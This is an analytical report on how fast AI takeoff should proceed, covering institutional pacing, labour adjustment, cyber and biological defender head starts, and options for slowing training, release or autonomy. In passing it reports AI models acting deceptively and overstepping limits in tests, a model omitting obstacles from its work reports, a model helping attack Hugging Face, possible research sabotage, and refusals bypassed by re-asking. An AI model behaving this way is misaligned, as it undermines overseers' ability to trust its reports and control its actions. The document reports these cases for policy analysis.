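The legal scholar Gary Marchant calls law's failure to keep up with technology the pacing problem. In a 2011 book, he blamed it on laws that assume technology stands still, and on legislatures, regulators and courts that have become slower at updating them. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), compares AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and politics to Treebeard, a tree-like creature who needs a full day to greet another tree. He argues that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. Amodei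 welcomed the first steps policymakers had taken by June 2026, but thought they were at least a year behind.

### How long a response takes

Institutions can respond to a harm in days or weeks if they already have the powers they need, though some fixed delays apply even in emergencies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the final trial results were announced. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that the delay was partly due to a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

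Revising a rule takes longer, and building a new system of regulation takes longer still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The duties will therefore start to apply at least six years and eight months after the proposal. The revision that postponed them took about eight months.

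These response times imply very different target paces. Suppose institutions can cope as long as the world changes by no more than $d$ years' worth of ordinary progress before their response is ready. If the response takes $L$ years and takeoff covers $N$ years of ordinary progress, takeoff must last at least

$$T=\frac{N\,L}{d}\ \text{years}$$

The table assumes that takeoff covers thirty years of ordinary progress and that institutions can tolerate five years' worth of change while they respond.

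| Response | Time it takes | Fastest acceptable progress | Shortest acceptable takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting with existing powers | 1 month | 60 times the ordinary speed | 6 months |
| Revising a rule | 8 months | 7.5 times | 4 years |
| Building a new system of regulation | 6 years 8 months | 0.75 times | 40 years |

The five-year tolerance is a guess, but the ratios between the rows don't depend on it. People who agree that institutions should keep up can therefore want a takeoff of six months or forty years, depending on what they expect institutions to do. In the last row, the criterion would rule out even progress at its ordinary speed.

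### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse, researchers at the nonprofit Forethought, expect AI that can replace human researchers to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine everything people discovered and built between 1925 and 2025 arriving in the decade after 1925.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" imagines the developments of the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would take place in late 1925, and people would walk on the moon by mid-1929. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Second World War would last about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the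 real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

If everything sped up equally, including thought and conversation, history would take the same course in less time. The danger comes from some things staying slow while others speed up. In another version of the thought experiment, technology advances at its historical speed but everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day.

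This is a good argument that some decisions need a minimum amount of time, but it doesn't show how many do. Most inventions of the past century never forced a leader to choose between war and peace within days. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the compressed century would pose distinctive problems, which people should prepare for now, but they don't claim that it would be worse than an ordinary one.

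They also expect progress to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, because researchers can do much of the work by reasoning or simulation, while drug development would still have to wait for slow experiments. In medicine, Amodei worries more that regulators will hold back progress than that they will miss important risks. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process, and he expects AI to overload that process with new candidates. Although he would slow down AI itself, in medicine he wants regulators to adapt by deciding now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some tests.

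### What cannot wait for later AI

If an aligned superintelligence could design good institutions, people might not need to prepare any. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this reasoning for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand is less worthwhile if AI will soon do it far better, and nanotechnology will probably come late enough for advanced AI to help manage it.

Other problems arise before the AI that could solve them exists. Someone could use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. If they then also controlled the superintelligence, nobody else could use it to undo the takeover.

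Some opportunities also exist only early on. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually serve for years. The people in charge after superintelligence arrives will still rely partly on what they learned before. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, but once one country had won, it would have no reason to share.

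A slower takeoff gives people more time for treaties and training, but it may not help with this bargain. If one country takes a clear lead in the second year of a ten-year takeoff, the remaining eight years come too late. The two countries would need to agree before takeoff or very early in it. In other cases, governments could delay the problem instead of slowing AI. For example, they could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems until they have used superintelligence to work out how to govern it.

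In 1980 the technology scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty with preparing early. People can't foresee a technology's effects while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they can see them, it is hard to change. Amodei uses this Collingridge dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first supported only laws that required transparency. When the company tried to write fixed safety requirements for its own future models, it found that it could spend 95% of its effort on unimportant requirements and still miss some of the biggest risks. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

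Slowing down eases the dilemma if officials use the time after the effects become visible. Some of the dilemma would remain, because a technology also becomes harder to change as customers come to depend on it and companies gain political influence. A ten-year takeoff would give regulators longer to act on what they saw, but it would also give the industry longer to organise against them.

### How fast to automate when workers adjust slowly

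Labour markets can take even longer to adjust than legislatures. Research cited in Levy Yeyati's *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026) found that employment and wage losses lasted more than a decade in parts of the United States exposed to Chinese import competition. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) notes that displaced workers in past episodes consistently recovered only part of their lost income. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates that the gains from changing jobs offset only half of workers' wage losses. One reason is that automation and AI tend to affect occupations with similar skills, so the jobs a displaced worker could most easily move to may be affected too.

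Economists have calculated how much a government should slow automation for the sake of such workers. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) model an economy in which machines gradually take over routine occupations and wages in those occupations fall. At first, about a tenth of workers change occupation each year. Some of them are unemployed or retraining for a time, and those who move permanently lose 18% of their productivity because their old skills don't fully transfer. Workers can't borrow to make up for lost income.

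Companies in this model automate too quickly because they ignore the timing of workers' income losses. Displaced workers are poorest early on, while still looking for a better occupation, so a given sum would help them more then than later. The government can tax automation but can't fully make up for workers' inability to borrow. Under its best policy, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to about 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

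Slowing down benefits displaced workers as much as a 0.80% rise in their consumption would, while other workers lose the equivalent of 0.19% and new generations 0.08%. Overall welfare rises by 0.20%. Beraja and Zorzi deliberately left reducing inequality out of the government's goals, so slowing down is worthwhile in their model on efficiency grounds alone.

*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion for a government that does want to help poorer workers. In its model, people choose between routine and non-routine work before their careers begin and can never switch. The government can see what people earn but not which kind of worker they are, so it can't simply pay routine workers more. A robot tax helps by narrowing the wage gap. The best rate is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second and 1% in the third. After that, the workers who chose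 their occupations before the tax began have retired, and the best rate falls to zero.

In their summary for VoxEU, the three economists say that today's automation differs from many earlier changes because it can happen so quickly. In the past, older workers often kept their jobs and their children did the adapting. On this view, a society naturally takes about one working life to adjust.

Both models support modestly slowing a process that already takes decades, but they can't show how much to slow a takeoff that would otherwise last 18 months. Beraja and Zorzi matched their model to American wages since 1980, and found in experiments with it that slowing automation brings larger gains if the wage gap opens faster than it did in reality. But consumption in their model rises by only 5.3% over 40 years. If AI made a country much richer, its government could more easily afford to compensate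 displaced workers and would have less reason to slow automation for their sake.

Both models also assume that some occupations remain safe from automation. If superintelligence could do nearly all cognitive work, many workers might have no better-paid occupation to move to, and a slowdown would only postpone their losses. The government would then need a new way to distribute income, such as the universal basic income that Amodei suggests. The best pace would depend on how long that system took to set up. Amodei sees wage insurance and tax incentives against layoffs as ways of "buying us time" until it is in place.

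Levy Yeyati's model also includes a limit on how many people can retrain at once. The share of jobs that AI eventually takes over, $\bar\imath$, is fixed, and companies' adoption of AI follows an S-shaped curve whose speed is $\kappa$ (kappa). The largest yearly flow of displaced workers is then

$$\frac{\bar\imath\,\kappa}{4}$$

Suppose AI eventually takes over half of all jobs. If the middle 80% of that change takes 22 years, at most 2.5% of the workforce loses its jobs in any one year. If it takes 4.4 years, the peak is 12.5%. Retraining programmes that could place 5% of the workforce a year would keep up with the slower change, but at the peak of the faster one they would fall behind by 7.5% of the workforce a year.

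In Levy Yeyati's model, some people who face long queues and low wages give up on finding work and never return. Companies ignore this harm, so they adopt AI faster than is best for society. Better retraining raises the best speed, so he recommends investing in retraining first and then letting adoption accelerate. His result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody who gives up returns. This is probably too pessimistic, since some people would return if wages rose.

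### Whether extra time produces adaptation

Institutions often change only under pressure. When Henry Ford reorganised his factory around the assembly line in 1913–14, output per worker tripled within 18 months, but annual staff turnover reached 370%. Ford then more than doubled wages overnight. Amodei sees a similar opportunity for change in politics, because evidence of AI's risks, early signs of economic disruption and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually willing to act. If AI had advanced half as fast, that pressure might also have come later.

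If institutions start adapting only after an alarming incident, that affects when to slow AI down more than whether to. Suppose legislators need three years after the incident to finish their work. An 18-month takeoff that began with the incident would end 18 months before they finished. Slowing AI after the incident would give them the time they need, while slowing it earlier would mostly delay the incident.

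AI could also help institutions work faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to improve forecasts, check arguments and broker agreements, though they warn that procurement rules, privacy concerns or distrust may keep officials from using it. AI can help draft a law in days, but notice periods and elections exist partly to give people time to object.

Even if AI only cut the time for revising a rule from eight months to three, the shortest acceptable takeoff in the table would fall from four years to 18 months. That is the same as in the full-speed example, so the criterion would no longer slow takeoff. Fist and Khan, writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, share some of this optimism in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They believe that with the right preparation, AI might advance faster and spread more widely than it does today while governments manage the risks.

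There is no agreed measure of whether institutions have adapted. An opinion article in The National cites three figures for 2025 that give very different impressions of how far companies have adopted AI. In a Stanford report, 88% of organisations surveyed used AI in at least one part of their business, but the use of AI agents was in single-digit percentages in almost every part. Generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis. Even constant use would not show that a company has adapted, because it may not have worked out who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake.

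A workable rule would need observable thresholds, such as a minimum share of displaced workers who find similarly paid work within a year. Without them, AI companies could always claim that society was ready, and opponents of AI could always deny it. The rule would also have to specify which institutions count, because AI development might never resume if every school system in the world had to be ready.

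### Slow adoption and fast laboratories

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economy already adapts to AI at a manageable speed. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the products companies build with those methods and from the use of those products. They expect widespread use to take decades, because people and organisations change slowly and are especially careful where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign them around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient to harm than restrict AI development.

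Some business people also see a large gap between what AI can do and what companies use. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says that most business customers don't use the newest models anyway. If so, slowing the most advanced AI would do little to protect jobs in the short term. The National's article uses the same gap to argue for a slowdown, since companies would lose little while they learned to use the models they already had.

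Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that most workplaces will change within months. But takeoff would happen mainly inside AI companies, which don't wait for other businesses to adopt their models. Claude's role in Anthropic's research, for example, grew much faster than an ordinary employer reorganises its work. Research inside AI companies also has limits. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That might slow takeoff, but any time schools and courts gained to adapt would be due to luck.

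Slow adoption may also end abruptly. If models keep improving while most companies barely use them, unused ability builds up, which is called a capability overhang. Companies adopt AI slowly today partly because they have to redesign work around it. An AI that could take over a job as it stands, or do the redesign itself, would remove much of that delay, and many employers might then switch within a few years of each other. In Levy Yeyati's model, that kind of surge would overwhelm retraining.

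Narayanan and Kapoor respond to fears about very capable AI by arguing that capability isn't the same as power, and that people can limit how much power they give AI systems. This is reassuring in the case of a bank or hospital that decides for itself when to trust AI with important decisions, but less so in the case of AI systems that act against people who never chose to use them. For example, OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face without anyone there having adopted them.

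## Letting cyber and biological defences get ahead first

An organisation that never uses AI may still have to defend itself against attackers who do. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software for a criminal can also find it for the hospital. Some people therefore want dangerous abilities to spread only after defenders have had time to use them, or at least prepare for them.

A defender head start is the time between when defenders get access to an ability and when anyone can use it without effective safeguards. If hospitals need 12 months to secure their software and have a five-month head start, they are exposed for seven months. A slower takeoff reduces this exposure if it lengthens the head start by more than it delays the defence.

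### Defensive acceleration and adaptation buffers

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls for speeding up protective technologies, such as air filters, early detection of viruses and secure software, without handing more power to central authorities. He calls this d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". According to 80,000 Hours, the essay inspired a startup incubator to launch a programme for founders working on such technologies.

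Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, responds to the objection he found most compelling, that there may not be time. People could build these defences in fifty years, but if superintelligence is six years away, they would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. He first proposes making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that isn't enough, he wants the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. For example, chips in large data centres could stop working unless three international bodies approved their use each week. He considers this a stopgap because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

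In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner starts from the same fall in costs. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster often runs on a gaming chip a couple of years later, so she argues that governments can't keep a given AI ability away from terrorists forever, and that keeping it from everyone would require ever more intrusive surveillance. She would rather use the time before the ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to make society harder to attack. The buffer begins once people can clearly foresee the ability, so better forecasts lengthen it without slowing AI. Short delays before developers publish powerful models also lengthen it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to restricting what models can do.

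Toner doubts that this would be enough if AI moved very fast and several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. That is an argument for a slower pace, but much depends on who slows down. The head start doubles if every developer goes half as fast, but it shrinks if only the leading company slows down, because its competitors catch up. A company with a six-month lead that pauses for three months has only a three-month lead when it resumes, so defenders get less time with its next model before others can match it.

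### Finding, patching and installing

To remove a flaw from software, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real, report it to the software's maintainers, and write and test a fix, called a patch. Users then have to install the patch. Attackers may discover the flaw by comparing the old version of the software with the new one, so users who install the patch late can be worse off than before it came out.

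In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave the model to about 50 partners instead of releasing it to the public. The partners in this programme, called Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By late May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

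Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, so this average probably leaves out the slowest cases. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

On Anthropic's public dashboard, which also counts less serious flaws, the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled between May and November. On 22 May the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws, 97 of them patched, as Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but almost 4,500 flaws remained unpatched. Maintainers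 had patched about three a day in between. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

The true backlog may be smaller. Anthropic sent about 3,200 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms, and Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. On the other hand, a patch listed on the dashboard may not yet be installed on users' computers.

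The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds Anthropic's data suspicious because the company withheld the details and so few flaws had been patched. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. There is independent evidence of a large advance, though. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen.

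OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, which it expanded in June. Verified defenders get tools that write and test patches, along with a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber that refuses fewer security requests, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). The company counts over 500,000 flaws as fixed based on its software's judgement, while human reviewers had marked about 70,000 as fixed. In August, OpenAI widened the programme for security companies that build its models into their own products, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

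Daybreak also pays security researchers to check findings and prepare patches before they reach open-source maintainers. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* page, this work has identified 858 possible flaws across 41 projects and produced 263 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 143. Expert help therefore seems useful, but it doesn't increase the number of maintainers. OpenAI cites research which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year.

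Companies that fix their own software can patch flaws faster than volunteer projects can. Anthropic says that customers of its security product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A head start of a few months may therefore be enough for a large software company but far too short for a volunteer project it depends on.

### How long the cyber head start lasts

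The head start lasts at most until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. The developer can't withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

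AISI gave two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and also tested them on simulated attacks against computer networks. On the short tasks, the stronger model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, asking again was usually enough to make it comply.

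If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026. By the start of November, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard. The industry's disclosure rules use up much of that lag. Researchers usually publish a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner, so a flaw patched just before the 90-day deadline can remain unpublished for four and a half months.

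Defenders may have longer than this. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps as quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release in July, was still significantly below the cyber frontier. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. But the head start could end early if attackers stole a closed model or got around its safeguards.

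### How long biological defences take

Biological defences often involve factories, buildings and clinical trials, which take longer than changes to code. Toner lists several defences that governments could start on now, though she stresses that she isn't an expert in biosecurity.

In DNA synthesis screening, suppliers of custom-made DNA compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and verify who the customer is. The software exists and many suppliers use it voluntarily, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't. An October 2023 executive order led to American rules that were due to apply to buyers with federal research funding from spring 2025. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise them. Even a measure that needs little new technology can therefore take years to put in place, and other countries have to adopt it as well.

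Early detection gives the other defences more time to work. Laboratories can test wastewater for known viruses fairly cheaply, but they can only notice an unknown one by sequencing much of the genetic material in a sample and recognising what is unusual. A national network also needs sampling sites, trained staff and a plan for responding to an alarm.

Protective equipment is probably the quickest defence to prepare. Hospitals in rich countries ran short of masks in early 2020 because demand rose everywhere at once. A government that buys in advance can spread its orders over a year or two. Reusable respirators can be stored for a long time and work against almost any airborne pathogen.

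Air disinfection also works when nobody knows which pathogen is spreading. Filters remove particles from the air, and ultraviolet lamps inactivate airborne viruses. Portable filters can be in place within months, but equipping most schools, offices and hospitals would take longer because there are millions of buildings, and owners renovate many of them only every few decades.

Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and many poor countries waited at least another year for large supplies. Governments can prepare factories and trial procedures in advance, but they can't test a vaccine against a virus nobody has seen. A vaccine that protects against a whole family of viruses would avoid this problem, but researchers have worked on a universal flu vaccine for decades without success.

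| Defence | Slowest part | Rough lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Manufacturing a stockpile | 1–3 years |
| DNA synthesis screening | Rules that cover nearly all suppliers | 2–5 years |
| Pathogen detection | A permanent network that can spot unknown viruses | 2–5 years |
| Vaccine against a new virus | Trials, then worldwide supply | 1 year for first doses, 2–3 for most people |
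| Air disinfection | Work on individual buildings | Months for portable filters, 10 years or more for most buildings |

These lead times are rough guesses from past experience, and an emergency budget could shorten them. Writing in 2025, Buterin imagined the year 2042, when pocket air testers recognise a new virus within a day of its sequencing and any modern clinic can make a vaccine within weeks. Even he, an optimist about these technologies, allowed 17 years for them.

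### A trial with novices in a laboratory

How urgent these defences are depends on how much AI helps untrained people make pathogens. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of its kind on this question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions working with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety filters switched off.

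Only four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

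The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into capable virologists within weeks. But so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed. At the lower rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The tasks were also separate and partly simplified, and nobody had to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, so success wouldn't have shown that a participant could carry out a whole attack. Failure doesn't show that trained people gain nothing from AI either, since they can recognise wrong answers that beginners accept. The models have since improved a great deal. If the result still holds, governments have more time to prepare than Toner feared when she suggested that the buffer for known pathogens had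 already begun, but they may have lost that time without noticing if it no longer does.

### Months for software, years for pandemics

Suppose that at full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and open-weight models trail by five and a half months, the middle of AISI's range. Suppose also that a slower takeoff lengthens this lag proportionally. Takeoff would then have to last about 3.3 years to give defenders a one-year head start, about 6.5 years for two years, and about 33 years for ten.

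AISI says we can't infer anything about other abilities from its cyber tests, so the biological lag could be quite different. The lag also may not grow in proportion to a slowdown, because falling chip prices could help followers even while the leaders go slowly. But the calculation shows why someone worried about software may be content with a few more months between models, while someone worried about pandemics may want decades.

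A government should wait for the defences that can be built quickly, and for the slower ones only if the quick ones leave a lot of danger. Suppose that general availability adds one percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophic pandemic, and that two years' work on screening and masks would remove 95% of this danger. Waiting those two years avoids two percentage points of risk. Waiting another eight years for air disinfection avoids only 0.4 more, which is less than the 0.8 added by a background hazard of 0.1% a year. If the quick measures removed only 80% of the danger, the longer wait would avoid 1.6 percentage points and be worthwhile.

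If biological and cyber defences require different speeds, biology should count for more, because a pandemic can keep spreading after a single mistake. People can restore their systems after most cyberattacks, although some attacks on hospitals or power grids would kill people. Cyber defences become more important if the attackers are AI systems trying to escape human control. Amodei fears that a swarm of them could take over much of the internet, and there might then be nobody able to restore it.

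Most work on biological defences can start before the dangerous ability exists, so a slower takeoff is not the only way to reconcile the needs of cyber and biological defence. A ten-year programme that began five years before the ability existed would need a head start of five years instead of ten. Developers might also withhold specific biological abilities while other progress continued.

### Whether defenders win if they have time

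All of this assumes that preparation works. In software, it may have to start again with every new model, because each may find many flaws that the last one missed. Mozilla had already used an earlier Claude model to look for flaws in Firefox, and then found over ten times as many with Mythos Preview. Anthropic hopes that defenders will eventually gain a permanent advantage, because developers can use AI to remove flaws before they release their software. This is plausible for new code from careful companies, but less so for old devices that nobody updates.

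Defences against pandemics are more durable if they don't depend on which pathogen is spreading. They also don't have to be perfect. In Buterin's imagined pandemic, about 60% of people wear masks and stay home when their air tester detects the virus. Together with widespread air filtering, this is enough for each infected person to infect fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak dies out. An attacker who can choose among many pathogens may still find one that spreads in a way nobody prepared for.

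Preparing for a superintelligence is even harder. Buterin hopes the same defences would help, because a hostile AI might try to hack computers, make a plague or manipulate people. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people, because humanity has long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none adapting to machines smarter than itself.

Defenders also have to use the time they get. Glasswing's partners acted quickly, but open-source maintainers couldn't keep up, and the American screening rules went back for revision. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience will eventually have to impose restrictions that are more onerous and less effective. A government could tie general availability to results, such as the share of critical systems with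 patches installed, instead of a fixed number of months, which would give developers a reason to pay for the patching.

A slower pace can also delay the defences. Glasswing's partners needed Mythos Preview to find the flaws, and many of them use it to write the patches. Holding back the model would have kept it from attackers, but the flaws would have stayed in the software. For cyber defence, it is therefore more useful to give only defenders each new model for a period than to slow the approach to it. Masks, air filters and screening rules don't need better AI, so a year to prepare them helps as much before an advance as after it. Vaccines lie in between, because AI may speed up their design much more than their trials.

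## Slowing capability, slowing release and limiting autonomy

A developer can slow down four things separately: training more capable models, using them inside the company, releasing them to the public, and letting them act without a person's approval. For example, giving a new model only to defenders for a time delays its release to everyone else but doesn't delay the next model.

| What slows down | Dangers this reduces | Dangers this leaves |
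|---|---|---|
| Training more capable models | All those that need new abilities, including a fast takeoff | Misuse and faults of existing models |
| Use inside the company | Recursive self-improvement, sabotage of research, accidents in internal work | Misuse of models already on the market, theft of the new one |
| Release to the public | Misuse by customers, sudden disruption of jobs and schools | Recursive self-improvement, internal accidents, theft, a private advantage for the company |
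| Action without approval | Unauthorised acts, errors that spread before anyone notices | Harmful advice to users, systems that break out of their limits |

In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements because it couldn't rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had critical cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

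### A model that never leaves the laboratory

Suppose a company finishes a model, A, that doubles the speed of its AI research. The next model, B, would make research four times as fast as it was without AI, and the one after that, C, eight times as fast. Each new model would take a year of research without AI. With A's help, the company finishes B in six months. It then finishes C in three months using B, and D in six weeks using C.

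| Policy | Months from A to B | Months from A to C | Months from A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows down | 6 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Every release comes a year late | 6 | 9 | 10.5 |
| The company never releases a model | 6 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Each model takes twice as long to develop | 12 | 18 | 21 |
| Human approval limits the speed-up to twofold | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Models do no AI research | 12 | 24 | 36 |

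Delaying release doesn't slow the company's research, because that research doesn't depend on customers having the model. If customers get model A after a year, the company has by then had model D for six weeks.

Withholding models could even speed up the company's research for a while. With the division of compute in Gan's model, a company that served no customers could nearly double its research compute. In the longer run, though, it would lose the revenue that pays for new chips. Withholding A would also slow competitors who would have used it in their own research, but not the company that has it.

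An unreleased model can also cause harm directly. Fortune (2026) reports that one played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety report published with the model in November 2026, warns that a model doing research could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or put weaknesses into research software. Such changes "may look like ordinary work" (quoted in Zvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), yet they could compromise the safety of later models.

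GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at its "High" threshold for self-improvement. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), before expanding its internal use of the model, the company tested the model's behaviour, better isolated its research systems and built Control Room, which monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. These precautions matter more for recursive self-improvement than the release date does.

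### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but cancelled the release because the model was deceptive and overstepped in tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. That suggests a model can miss this bar and still be good enough for internal use.

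The cancellation protected users from a flawed model, but OpenAI kept the base model (the product of the first large stage of training) for further work, so it retained the capability it had already built. The cancellation also did not stop the company from developing a successor or using AI in its research.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. Its predecessor had been due in October, so users waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new version. The new model still had a related fault, in that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work.

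OpenAI also made a separate decision to slow training. The week before it cancelled the release, it announced a temporary halt to training its top models on tasks with external tools, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. By the time GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI had resumed training but limited what the models could do during it by cutting off their internet access, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

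### Releasing in small steps

The main argument against holding models back is that people learn from using them. If task length doubles every four months, as the rule of thumb for the Epoch index implies, a company that releases a model every four months exposes the public to one doubling at a time. If it releases nothing for a year, the next model brings an eightfold jump.

Regular releases that all come a year late wouldn't cause such jumps. The public would still see one doubling every four months, but the company would have models that could do tasks eight times as long as public models could. If progress doubled in speed, the same one-year delay would make those tasks 64 times as long. A fixed delay therefore gives the company a growing private lead during an accelerating takeoff.

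*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 essay by two people outside OpenAI, reconstructs the company's reasons for releasing models as it built them. Release can produce evidence about how well alignment works, prompt regulators to act, and help people get used to AI. If one company holds back, another may release something similar later, and the public then faces a larger jump.

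These are good reasons to release models that are safe enough, but release mostly shows how customers use a model. The attack on Hugging Face began during internal testing, so a more gradual release could not have revealed the problem earlier. A company can share what it learns from internal use without releasing the model, for example by reporting incidents or giving outside evaluators access.

### Building sooner to prevent an overhang

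In 2023, Sam Altman went further and argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that building advanced AI sooner seemed more likely to lead to a slow takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A compute overhang is a stock of chips that developers could use to train much stronger models but haven't used yet. It is one form of capability overhang. Another is better algorithms that nobody has used in a large model.

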